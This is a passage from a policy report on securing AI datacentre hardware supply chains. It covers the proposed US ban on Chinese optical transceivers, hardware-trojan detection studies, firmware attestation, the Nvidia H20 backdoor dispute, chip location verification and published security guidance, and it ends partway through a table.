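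Nothing public suggests that anyone planted these flaws. Shah and Feldman write that flaws in management systems, GPUs and cooling systems "routinely surface". A ban on Chinese suppliers would not have prevented any of the three flaws, since they were in products from American companies and from Lenovo, a Hong Kong-listed company that sells widely to American businesses. The FCC's July 2026 rule on components would not have helped either, because most BMC chips come from ASPEED, a Taiwanese company that is not on the Covered List.

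Datacentre owners have some advantages over phone companies. They can put their BMCs on a separate network with no route to the internet, whereas a base station has to serve the public. The largest owners can also use OpenBMC, free firmware whose source code anyone can read. An owner that builds OpenBMC itself knows what firmware it has installed, though it still has to trust the chip underneath. British inspectors struggled for years to establish what software was installed on Huawei's products.

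### What an optical transceiver can do

Optical transceivers are the part of an AI datacentre where Chinese companies are strongest. Almost every switch port uses one of these plug-in modules, and a typical AI datacentre has millions of them, according to *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. A single cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips needs nearly 18,500.

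On 4 August 2026 Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models, which officials hoped to publish before the end of the year. Officials fear that someone could use the transceivers to steal data, install malware or disrupt datacentres. Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* reported that Divyansh Kaushik, of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, told Reuters that transceivers "definitely pose a risk" and that the supply chain should be secure "from the get-go". Supporters of the ban also want to avoid a repeat of Huawei, whose equipment the government discovered too late to remove cheaply.

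The market research company Cignal AI replied that there was "no bona fide security risk". A transceiver only turns electrical signals into light and back. It can't store or analyse data at the speed the data passes through it, and it has no management connection to the outside. The switch it plugs into controls it, and that switch is not Chinese. Many of the largest datacentre operators also encrypt the traffic with the MACsec standard before it reaches the transceiver.

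Encrypting links is a good defence against data theft, because the module then carries only scrambled data and has no obvious way to send even that to its maker. Encryption also protects against someone tapping the fibre, whoever made the module. But Cignal AI says that operators specify MACsec encryption "in many cases", so some links are presumably unprotected. MACsec is also an Ethernet standard, and some AI clusters use other kinds of network.

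MACsec encryption would also make it hard to sabotage a training run, because the receiving equipment can reject data that was changed on the way. A faulty or malicious module could still slow the network, but the operator would see errors on that link and could try another module.

Cignal AI's reply applies less to shutdown, because a module doesn't need an outside connection to stop working and encryption won't keep it running. But a manufacturer that made thousands of modules fail at once would ruin its own business. Innolight earned 62 per cent of its revenue in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*. Chinese law could still compel Innolight, like Huawei, to act against its own interests.

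There is no public case of a Chinese supplier using transceivers to get at data, according to Fusion Worldwide's *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban*, though Fusion trades in these modules and would not want customers to fear them. Two network equipment vendors, speaking anonymously in Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*, suspected that the government was really worried about depending on China for supplies. That is a more convincing reason for a ban, because Beijing could hurt datacentre construction by stopping exports, without hiding any code in a module.

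The comparison with Huawei works better for cost than for espionage. Cignal AI rejects the comparison partly because American networks only ever contained about $150 million of Huawei equipment. But the FCC approved almost $5 billion to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. Although that sum also covers towers and labour, it shows that removing a supplier late can cost many times what the equipment did. If another supplier can deliver replacements, transceivers should be much cheaper to replace, because a technician can unplug one by hand.

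### How much of the supply is Chinese

Press reports on the proposed ban gave several figures for China's share of the market, and these measure different things. Reuters's figure for Innolight, 27 per cent, matches an estimate in Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026). The electronics trade publication I-Connect007 published estimates from the Taiwanese research company TrendForce, and The Next Web cited figures from LightCounting, which specialises in optical equipment.

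| Figure | Source of the estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | Counterpoint Research | Innolight's share of transceiver revenue in 2025 |
| 34% | Cignal AI | Innolight's share of revenue from datacentre-type optical components in early 2026 |
| About 60% | Counterpoint Research, Cignal AI | All Chinese makers' share of revenue |
| Nearly two thirds | Counterpoint Research | All Chinese makers' share of units supplied |
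| 56% | TrendForce | Chinese makers' share of contract manufacturing capacity in 2026 |
| Over 60% | LightCounting | Innolight and Eoptolink's combined share of modules of 800 gigabits a second and faster |

The two figures for Innolight differ partly because Cignal AI's 25 per cent share is for a year earlier, before the company's revenue doubled. The gap between Chinese makers' shares of units and revenue probably means their average module is cheaper.

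These measures are easy to confuse. The headline of *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) describes TrendForce's 56 per cent as a market share, although it is a share of production capacity, not sales. LightCounting counts seven Chinese companies among the top ten suppliers, while the Foundation for American Innovation counts eight.

LightCounting's figure matters most for AI, because AI clusters use the fastest modules and two companies supply most of them. Nvidia also sells other companies' modules under its own brand. Fusion Worldwide, citing Counterpoint Research, says Innolight and Eoptolink supply about 60 per cent of Nvidia's 800-gigabit modules. A developer that buys everything from Nvidia might therefore think it has no Chinese equipment when it has thousands of Chinese modules.

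Other companies could not quickly replace this supply. Counterpoint Research doubts that Western manufacturers could take on Innolight and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months. Vendors told Fierce Network that setting up American production would take two to three years if rushed, and moving the whole supply chain could take five to ten. Innolight sold $2.6 billion of components in the first quarter of 2026, while Applied Optoelectronics, an American competitor, sold $81 million, according to Cignal AI.

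The main shortage is of factories that can assemble and test modules. Western companies already supply many of the advanced parts inside Chinese modules. The signal-processing chips come from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell, and many of the lasers come from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. This weakens the espionage argument a little, since the chip that handles the data is usually American, but the Chinese company still assembles the finished module.

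Western modules depend on China too. Their lasers need indium phosphide, and China refines about 70 per cent of the world's indium, according to Fusion Worldwide. TrendForce warns that Beijing could respond to a ban by restricting materials for lasers. If it did, a ban on finished modules would also leave American datacentres short of parts for the replacements.

### What "new" and "Chinese" would mean

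The effect of the ban would depend on how the FCC defined a new model. If it left authorised models on the market, as it did when it listed routers, datacentres could keep buying most of the 800-gigabit modules they use now. Any new variant would need a new authorisation, as Morrison Foerster explains. The ban would matter more for 1.6-terabit modules, which are just entering wide use, and for the generation after that, which Cignal AI expects in 2028.

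One vendor quoted by Fierce Network said that a ban would stop "virtually" all datacentre construction in the United States. That seems exaggerated if existing models are exempt. But manufacturers often revise a module to make it cheaper or to use a different chip, and Cignal AI expects the FCC to treat these revisions as new models. Supplies of an authorised model could then shrink, as they did for consumer routers when the original parts ran out.

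The other problem is deciding what counts as Chinese. Innolight and Eoptolink have been building factories in South-East Asia, and Innolight uses the brand TeraHop outside China. Cignal AI asks whether a TeraHop module assembled in Malaysia with an American chip and American lasers would be Chinese, and what would happen if Cisco put its own label on an Innolight module.

A rule against modules made in China would not cover those from Innolight's Thai factories. A rule that named companies would cover their products wherever they are made, but officials would have to trace affiliates and relabelled products. Cignal AI sees a hint of this second approach in Reuters's report but says it is unknown which approach the rule will take. The law firm Arnold & Porter expects that, if the FCC follows its recent practice, it will cover all foreign-produced transceivers, including those that American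 companies design and assemble abroad, and offer conditional approvals.

Such a rule would be hard to evade, but it would also cover nearly the whole market, since a vendor quoted by Fierce Network said that nobody makes transceivers in the United States "at any volume". Officials would then decide which companies could supply American datacentres. Their decisions might have little to do with security, because when approving other products, officials have mainly asked companies to plan for American production.

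TrendForce points out that switches containing restricted modules might also be unable to get FCC authorisation. The problem would grow with co-packaged optics, a newer design that builds the optical parts into the switch. An operator can unplug a distrusted transceiver but would have to replace the whole switch if the distrusted part were built in.

### From a shelved rule to a draft ban

The transceiver proposal revives a narrower version of restrictions that the Commerce Department had drafted on the sale of Chinese equipment for American datacentres. The department had drafted them under its powers over technology from foreign adversaries. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the Trump administration had shelved them along with other measures against Chinese technology. Shah and Feldman say the administration wanted to avoid antagonising Beijing after a dispute over rare earths, the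 metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. Cignal AI links the decision to the trade truce of October 2025.

The administration was willing to leave all Chinese datacentre equipment unrestricted while it negotiated over trade. Delaying a rule for trade diplomacy is understandable, but it makes the security case look less urgent. The administration may have judged the danger small, or thought that losing access to rare earths would be worse.

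Separately, the Pentagon added the transceiver maker Innolight to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. Deputy Secretary of War Stephen Feinberg had recommended adding Innolight and another transceiver maker, Eoptolink, in October 2025, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The listing restricts government purchasing but does not stop private companies such as Microsoft from buying Innolight's modules.

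China announced countermeasures the day after the August report on the draft ban. It began reviewing exports of drones and drone parts to the United States case by case and barred the American company Compliance Testing from doing business in China because it had worked with the FCC. Beijing presented these steps as a response to several recent American restrictions, including the listings of drones, robots and inverters, so they are not clear evidence of how it would react to a transceiver ban alone. China's embassy in Washington separately promised "necessary measures" against any action that materially harmed China's interests.

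The FCC's July rule on components from companies on the Covered List did not apply to optical transceivers from Innolight and Eoptolink, because neither company was on the list. *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) reported this in mid-September, but its headline did not mean that the FCC had dropped the import ban. The rule would apply to the two companies' components as soon as the FCC listed them, so *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers* (Li, 2026) could also be right to warn, a month earlier, that the rule created new compliance risks for transceivers.

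As of 10 November 2026, the FCC was reportedly still considering the ban. Microsoft had met the White House science office and the National Security Council to argue against it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*, which cited Reuters. The company is building 35 datacentres in the United States and plans 134 more. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, was also lobbying against the ban.

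## Whether a buyer can check an AI chip

A ban on Chinese transceivers would not affect the most sensitive part of an AI datacentre, the accelerator. Most developers can't avoid both Nvidia's designs and TSMC's factories, so switching supplier is unlikely to protect them. They could inspect the product instead, as Britain did with Huawei's base stations. That is harder with a chip, because its behaviour depends partly on circuits too small to see with visible light. An update can't remove a malicious circuit.

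### Where someone could alter a chip

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip's circuitry during design or manufacture. It might leak information or act as a kill switch. Nobody has publicly confirmed one in an AI accelerator.

Nvidia's engineers use a programming language for hardware to describe what a new chip should do. Design software turns the description into a layout of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform one simple operation. Nvidia sends the layout to TSMC, which makes a set of masks (stencils for printing the pattern onto silicon) and uses them to produce thousands of identical chips. TSMC or a subcontractor then joins each processor to memory chips from other companies in a single package.

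| Stage | Who controls it for a recent Nvidia accelerator | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, using software from companies such as Synopsys and Cadence | A dishonest employee, a government order or compromised design software |
| Licensed blocks | Outside companies, such as Arm for the processor cores in the Grace chips that accompany many accelerators | A supplier hides something in a block that Nvidia cannot fully examine |
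| Fabrication | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Someone changes the layout or the masks |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | A memory maker alters its own chips |
| Packaging | TSMC, with subcontractors such as Amkor | Someone swaps or adds a chip |

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) warns that one employee with access to the files, or an outsider who intercepted them, might be enough to tamper with a chip during fabrication. TSMC has a very strong commercial reason to prevent this, but it could happen even if the company is honest, just as Huawei's honesty would not have protected Australia if Chinese intelligence had recruited its technicians.

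The stage that matters most depends on the buyer. An American developer would probably focus on fabrication and packaging, and a Chinese ministry would probably focus on the design.

### Comparing a finished chip with its design

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 security conference paper by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, reports the main public test of whether inspectors could find a trojan in a finished chip. Moos had designed several chips during his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and the files that the factory had worked from. They used four chips from progressively finer manufacturing generations: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres.

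According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Moos could not alter finished chips, so he changed the design files instead. The chips then differed from the files much as they would have if a factory had tampered with them. For each chip, he made ten small changes at random places. In four, the chip contained a working cell where the file showed only filler, and in six it contained a different cell from the one the file showed.

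His colleagues did not know where the changes were. They removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the file.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
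| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging and analysis | 36 | 26 | 58 | 40 |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. There were 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, about one in 6,600, which is few enough to check by eye. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. A single speck can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip, so the researchers expected better results from a clean room and a microscope built for photographing chips. Puschner said the findings justified "cautious optimism".

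The method would be much harder to use on an accelerator. The team examined areas of one to two square millimetres, while the main chip in Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, measures 814. At the speed the team achieved on its 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph an H100, and the same error rate would produce about 300,000 false alarms. Both figures are rough, because specialised microscopes are faster and large parts of an accelerator are memory, not logic cells. But the H100's features are also much smaller than any the team examined, so an inspector would need sharper pictures.

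The score of 37 out of 40 also makes detection look easier than it would be against a skilled attacker, because Moos placed his changes at random. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images with a better way of comparing cells, and they missed none of the 40 changes and had fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But when they compared all the cells of equal width that do different jobs, they found some pairs that their method could not tell apart. There were five in the 28-nanometre chip's cell library, one each in the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries, and none in the 65-nanometre library. An inspector would miss most swaps within such a pair.

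Sharper pictures of the same kind might not help, because the visible patterns match. Other imaging methods might tell some of the cells apart by showing how the factory treated the silicon, but using them across a whole chip would be expensive. Dorschel and colleagues recommend a cheaper defence, in which a chip's designers identify the lookalike cells in advance and avoid using them, with little loss of space or speed. A buyer cannot do this to a finished chip.

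Neither team tested anything newer than 28 nanometres, a process that dates from around 2011. The 28-nanometre library was clearly the worst of the four, but the trend was uneven, so it is hard to say how the processes used to make current accelerators would compare.

Both studies also assume that the design was clean when it left the designer. A trojan that Nvidia or one of its licensors put into the design would match the file. Like binary equivalence, in which British inspectors tried to match Huawei's firmware to its source code, the comparison depends on the maker. Nvidia would have to hand over its chip layouts, which are among its most valuable secrets. Nvidia could therefore use the method to check TSMC, but its customers could not use it to check Nvidia.

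Because the inspection destroys the chip, a buyer can test only a sample. One specimen would be enough to reveal tampering with the masks, since every chip printed from them would have the same change. Sampling is much less reliable if someone swapped individual chips during packaging or delivery. If one chip in every hundred were altered, a buyer would have to destroy 69 to have an even chance of finding an altered one.

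### Checks that leave the chip intact

*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes three approaches besides imaging. Engineers can search a design for suspicious circuits before manufacture, build sensors and self-tests into the chip, or take electrical measurements and look for units that behave oddly.

Electrical testing would suit a buyer best, because it leaves the chip usable and could cover every unit. But an inspector needs to know what normal looks like, and if every chip in a batch has the same trojan, none will look odd. Tests can also miss a circuit that does nothing until a particular event occurs. Built-in sensors come from the same designer and factory as the rest of the chip, so they are only as trustworthy as those companies.

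Searching the design is the only one of these methods aimed at trojans that were in it from the start. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey of how language models could help with this work, uses part of Nvidia's Deep Learning Accelerator as its case study, an open-source design that Nvidia published for others to use in their own chips. If AI makes such reviews cheaper, Nvidia could more thoroughly examine the blocks it licenses. Buyers of its datacentre chips would benefit only indirectly, because Nvidia keeps those designs secret.

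### What attestation proves

Buyers are better placed to check firmware than circuits. Attestation, the signed report on a device's firmware and settings, depends on a hardware root of trust, a small part of the chip that has to be sound because the other checks start from it. The details differ between products, but the process usually works like this:

1. During manufacture, the maker gives each chip its own secret key and signs a certificate for it.
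2. When the chip starts, it runs a short program that nobody can change after manufacture. The program checks the maker's signature on the next piece of firmware and refuses to run it if the signature is wrong.
3. The program also calculates a fingerprint of that firmware, a number that changes if any part of the firmware changes, and stores it where later software can't rewrite it. Each piece of firmware then does the same for the next.
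4. The buyer's software sends the chip a random number and asks for a report.
5. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprints, its settings and the random number, which shows that the report is new and not a copy of an old one.
6. The buyer checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones, which normally comes from the maker.

This is useful protection against anyone except the maker. If a thief or an intelligence agency replaced the firmware during delivery, the fingerprint would not match. Shah and Feldman's dishonest contractor would also need a valid key for the altered component. An owner can also quickly learn what thousands of machines are running.

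A valid signature shows only that the maker approved the firmware, not that the maker is honest or competent. If a government secretly ordered a company to sign a malicious update, the chip would accept the update and report it accurately, and the firmware's fingerprint would match the company's list. Juniper's customers would have had the same problem in 2015, because the unauthorised code was in the company's official releases.

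The fingerprints also don't reveal a hardware trojan, because they describe only firmware. A trojan inside the root of trust might even produce false reports. Ordinary mistakes in the root of trust can be serious too. Supermicro's first fix for its BMC's firmware checks failed to stop attackers from getting malicious firmware past them. Researchers have also used physical attacks to defeat some attested systems.

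An owner can slightly reduce its dependence on the maker by keeping its own records. It can delay updates until someone has examined them, and investigate any machine whose fingerprints differ from the rest.

### Open designs and outside reviewers

In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, an open-source root of trust meant to be easier to examine. Companies can build it into their own chips. Anyone can read the design and look for flaws, and a thorough review is realistic because the design is tiny compared with a whole accelerator.

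Publishing the design doesn't prove that a particular chip contains it. To check that, an inspector would still need a microscope and the layout of the finished chip, which its maker would probably keep secret. Caliptra also does no more than identify the firmware that runs after it, so it can show that a chip is running version 12 of a program but not whether version 12 is safe.

The Open Compute Project, an industry body whose members share designs for datacentre hardware, started a programme called S.A.F.E. in 2023 to help buyers check firmware. A manufacturer hires an approved security company, which reads the firmware's source code in private and then issues a short report with the firmware's fingerprint and the flaws that remain. A buyer can compare that fingerprint with the one in a chip's attestation report to learn whether the chip is running the version the company reviewed.

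This kind of review is close to what the Huawei centre spent years trying to achieve, and it shares some of the centre's weaknesses. The manufacturer pays, the reviewer has to confirm that the source code produces the released firmware, and urgent patches can't wait for a review. A company that buys accelerators by the hundred thousand can insist on a review, but a university buying 50 probably can't.

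### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20 accelerator for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. In the summer of 2025 the Chinese government treated the chip much as Western governments had treated Huawei's equipment. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reported that the summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales.

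Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) summarised the complaint as concerning tracking and remote shutdown technology in the chip. In a statement reported by TRT World, the CAC gave two reasons for its suspicion: US lawmakers had called for advanced exported chips to have tracking functions, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. The CAC did not name the experts, and its statement described no test or specific flaw.

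Chinese sources were fairly careful about the accusation. The state news agency Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) called the security risks "alleged". Pan Helin, who advises China's industry ministry, discussed what would follow "if Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks", according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". In August its chief security officer, David Reber, went further and argued that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. The CAC asked Nvidia for supporting material, but it is hard to think of any that would have settled the question. Nvidia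 could have shown the regulator source code and design files, but the regulator would have had to trust that they were complete and matched the chips on sale.

The public evidence against the H20 was much weaker than the evidence against Huawei. The CAC had no equivalent of the British centre's reports, and nobody had alleged a specific attack like the one alleged in Australia. The CAC's argument about legal power is closer to the one made against Huawei. Washington had already used export controls to decide which chips Nvidia could sell to China, and Beijing could reasonably fear that Washington might give the company other orders. Nvidia could challenge such an order in an American court, but that would do little to reassure a Chinese ministry.

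Beijing also had a commercial motive, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy chips from Huawei and other domestic makers. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government had told new datacentres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel their orders. Like the American listings of foreign-made drones and routers, the order covered a whole category of foreign products, so no public finding about the H20 could have been the whole reason for it. The 30 per cent rule would have kept removal costs fairly low, because most of the equipment was not yet in use.

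### Checking where a chip is

The proposals that the CAC complained about are meant to stop smuggling. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have ended up in places where they are forbidden. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

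The most ambitious kind of check uses the speed of light to estimate how far away a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is probably no more than 200 kilometres away. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't speed up the signal to make it seem closer. The method works only if the chip's signing key stays secret, because anyone with the key could answer from somewhere else.

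Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to identify a building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software versions of the check as feasible in the near term, while versions built into the hardware and strongly protected against tampering still need research.

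In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, recalled that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

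Nvidia's products support Foster's account. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) reported that the company had built a software update that could show which country a chip was in. The update used the chip's confidential computing features, which protect data while the chip processes it. Nvidia told Wccftech that customers could choose whether to install it. The wider service, Fleet Intelligence, also monitors the health of chips and checks their integrity, and Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service estimates a chip's location from server data and the delay in its communications.

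On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a larger compliance programme. Companies outside the United States that rent out accelerators, known as neoclouds, will have to use Fleet Intelligence, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US Commerce Department uses Fleet Intelligence records in its audits, and the system already covers more than 100,000 accelerators. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

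The CAC was therefore partly right in 2025. Nvidia's chips could support location checks, as the regulator had suspected, although Nvidia planned to offer its software first for Blackwell, a newer generation than the H20. But the ability to add this function doesn't show that the H20 was already reporting its location, and nothing published supports the claim about remote shutdown. The location tool isn't a backdoor under Zdziarski's definition, since Nvidia has announced it and the owner agrees to install it. The owner's agreement will mean less, though, once a foreign cloud company has to agree in order to get the chips.

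The bill's supporters can point out that reporting a location is much less dangerous than a kill switch. The strongest objection is that foreign buyers have no good way to confirm that the software does nothing else. They already have that problem with every update Nvidia signs, so location checks may add less risk than Beijing implied. Still, a law requiring the checks would give Chinese officials an easy argument for domestic chips and could make buyers in neutral countries wonder what Washington might require next.

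Critics also doubt that the bill would catch enough smugglers. A smuggled chip that never connects to the internet will not answer a location request, though the missing reply would at least show which chips to look for. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose periodic site inspections or inventories instead of location requests. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspectors need to arrive at random times or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move incriminating chips before a visit. Rehman, who has no legal training, also thinks the department's one-year deadline for imposing the requirement is too long.

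The Chip Security Act had not become law by 4 December 2026, but its chances had improved considerably. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval needed to attach the act and two others from the group to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of those two would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If both it and the Chip Security Act became law, most of the chips subject to location checks would be in countries that the United States still allows to buy them.

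## Choosing safeguards for AI hardware

Location checks help a government find out where its chips have gone, but they don't help a company decide what to put in a new datacentre. The company has to judge dozens of kinds of equipment, often within a few months, and has nothing like Britain's Huawei centre to advise it. But unlike the phone companies, it can settle many of these questions before it signs an order.

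### Six steps

The history of the telecom and camera bans suggests an order for the work:

1. List the parts, including the ones inside other companies' products. Australian departments did not know how many Hikvision and Dahua devices they had until a senator's questions turned up more than 900.
2. Rank the parts by the worst thing a hostile one could do. German operators must replace Huawei's management software but can keep its antennas, which makes sense if the software can reach thousands of masts at once.
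3. Ask what anyone can test, how long it would take and whether the maker has to help. British inspectors first tried to match Huawei's software to its source code in 2011, and it was 2019 before they verified eight builds.
4. Limit what each part can reach, whoever made it. The Salt Typhoon hackers got into American carriers through equipment from trusted suppliers.
5. Find a second supplier that can really deliver. Britain let Huawei keep selling fibre broadband equipment for a time because Nokia was the only established alternative.
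6. Plan the removal before installing anything. The FCC first put the cost of replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment at $1.8 billion and later approved almost $5 billion.

This order saves effort. Inspectors are scarce, so a buyer should test only the parts that rank high, and there is little point in testing a part if a trusted supplier sells an equally good one for about the same price. If a part ranks high but nobody can test it properly and nobody else sells it, as is nearly the case with accelerators, the buyer has to rely almost entirely on limiting the part's reach.

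Regulators can use the same steps, but some suit them better than others. They can trace hidden affiliates, demand lists of components and draw on secret intelligence. They usually can't see how a company has set up its network, so limiting what the hardware can reach falls mostly to the buyer.

### What the published guidance asks for

Most guidance on protecting AI models starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. It defines five security levels, from SL1, which is roughly what any careful company already does, to SL5, which should have a plausible chance of stopping the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

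RAND's list of possible targets for supply chain attacks includes GPUs, security keys, printers and the electric wiring in the walls, and the accusations against Huawei and ZTE are one of its examples. In another, thieves stole financial data on 110 million customers of the American retailer Target after getting in through the company that serviced its heating and air conditioning. RAND also cites Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the company, which gave them access to the secrets of dozens of countries. A government that chose its suppliers by nationality would probably have considered Crypto AG safe because it was Swiss.

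At SL1, however, RAND's only supply chain measure is to check the reputation of important software before adopting it. The detailed hardware requirements come from later work on the higher levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, is designed to counter an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It focuses on measures that a developer can't add quickly.

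Their draft covers most of the six steps. Under it, a developer should keep an inventory of its suppliers, investigate suppliers up to four or five tiers away, and put security terms in its contracts that also bind subcontractors. It should test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, and inspect critical hardware before use and periodically afterwards, for example with X-rays and electrical tests. It should have several suppliers for critical components "where feasible" and take other precautions where the market doesn't allow this.

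The strictest requirements limit access to the most valuable models. The network that holds them has no outside connection, and only a small, heavily restricted part of it can access the weights. Physical limits on the connections out of that part stop anyone from copying the weights quickly, even if every other defence fails. Data sent over an encrypted link between two sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so an attacker would have to defeat both. The NSA calls this practice the "Rule of Two".

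The draft is much weaker on whether buyers can trust the chip itself. Thiergart and colleagues accept that anyone able to alter a chip during manufacture could install backdoors that bypass every other defence. They want chip makers to guard against tampering at each stage of design and production, which leaves buyers dependent on those companies.

US government guidance on securing AI hardware is still incomplete. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July 2026 draft for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write that AI datacentres lack established security standards. They describe the AI hardware supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured, and count firmware attacks among the most significant threats. But they leave the supply chain, the building and the power and cooling controls to separate work. NIST has a general guide to supply chain risk, SP 800-161, which Thiergart and colleagues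 tell developers to follow for most hardware. It applies to any organisation, so it gives a buyer a method but no advice about particular AI parts.

More specific documents are coming. The agenda for NIST's July workshop (NIST, 2026) lists a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework for AI datacentre security from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that regulators have often built NIST publications into their expectations.

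The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is more direct about China. Its *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, recommends that governments map the datacentre parts that come from China and move those supply chains to more trusted places. It also argues for acting early, because building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, which is sometimes impossible.

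### The 2027 ban on certain Chinese chips

Congress has already passed one ban that follows several of these steps. From 23 December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronic products or services that contain chips from the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC or the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The government can add other companies that it links to a country of concern. The FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing rules, sets out how the ban would work in its proposed rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026).

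A company bidding for a federal contract would have to make a reasonable inquiry into the chips in its products and certify the result. If it later found a banned chip, it would have 72 hours to report it, although the law allows up to 60 days. The law protects a company from civil liability if it reports a banned chip in another company's product. To get the same protection for its own products, it must also show a thorough, documented effort to find and remove such chips. This protection is a sensible way to get accurate inventories, because a supplier that expected a lawsuit would have a good reason not to look for banned chips.

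The ban doesn't require agencies to remove anything, and they can keep buying spare parts for equipment they already own. If a commercial product has no alternative source, agencies can continue to buy it until 23 December 2028. Manufacturers have had five years' notice. They may need that time because compliance could mean redesigning products, as Wiley warns in *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*. The FCC, by contrast, listed foreign-made routers over a weekend and then had to let manufacturers replace parts they could no longer get.

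The ban will probably have little direct effect on AI hardware, because accelerators and their memory mostly come from other companies. The banned chips are more likely to turn up in storage drives and in small supporting roles, such as managing power. The ban doesn't apply to private buyers, though it could help them a little. Contractors that the FAR Council counts as covered semiconductor companies would have to tell their non-government customers about banned chips too, and the Commerce Department plans to publish a list of the affected companies.

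### A training cluster, part by part

Suppose an American developer is planning a training cluster similar to the Nvidia GB200 cluster that needs nearly 18,500 optical transceivers. The developer has to choose accelerators, BMC firmware for its servers, transceivers, and cameras for the building.

| Part | Who can supply it | Worst likely harm | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
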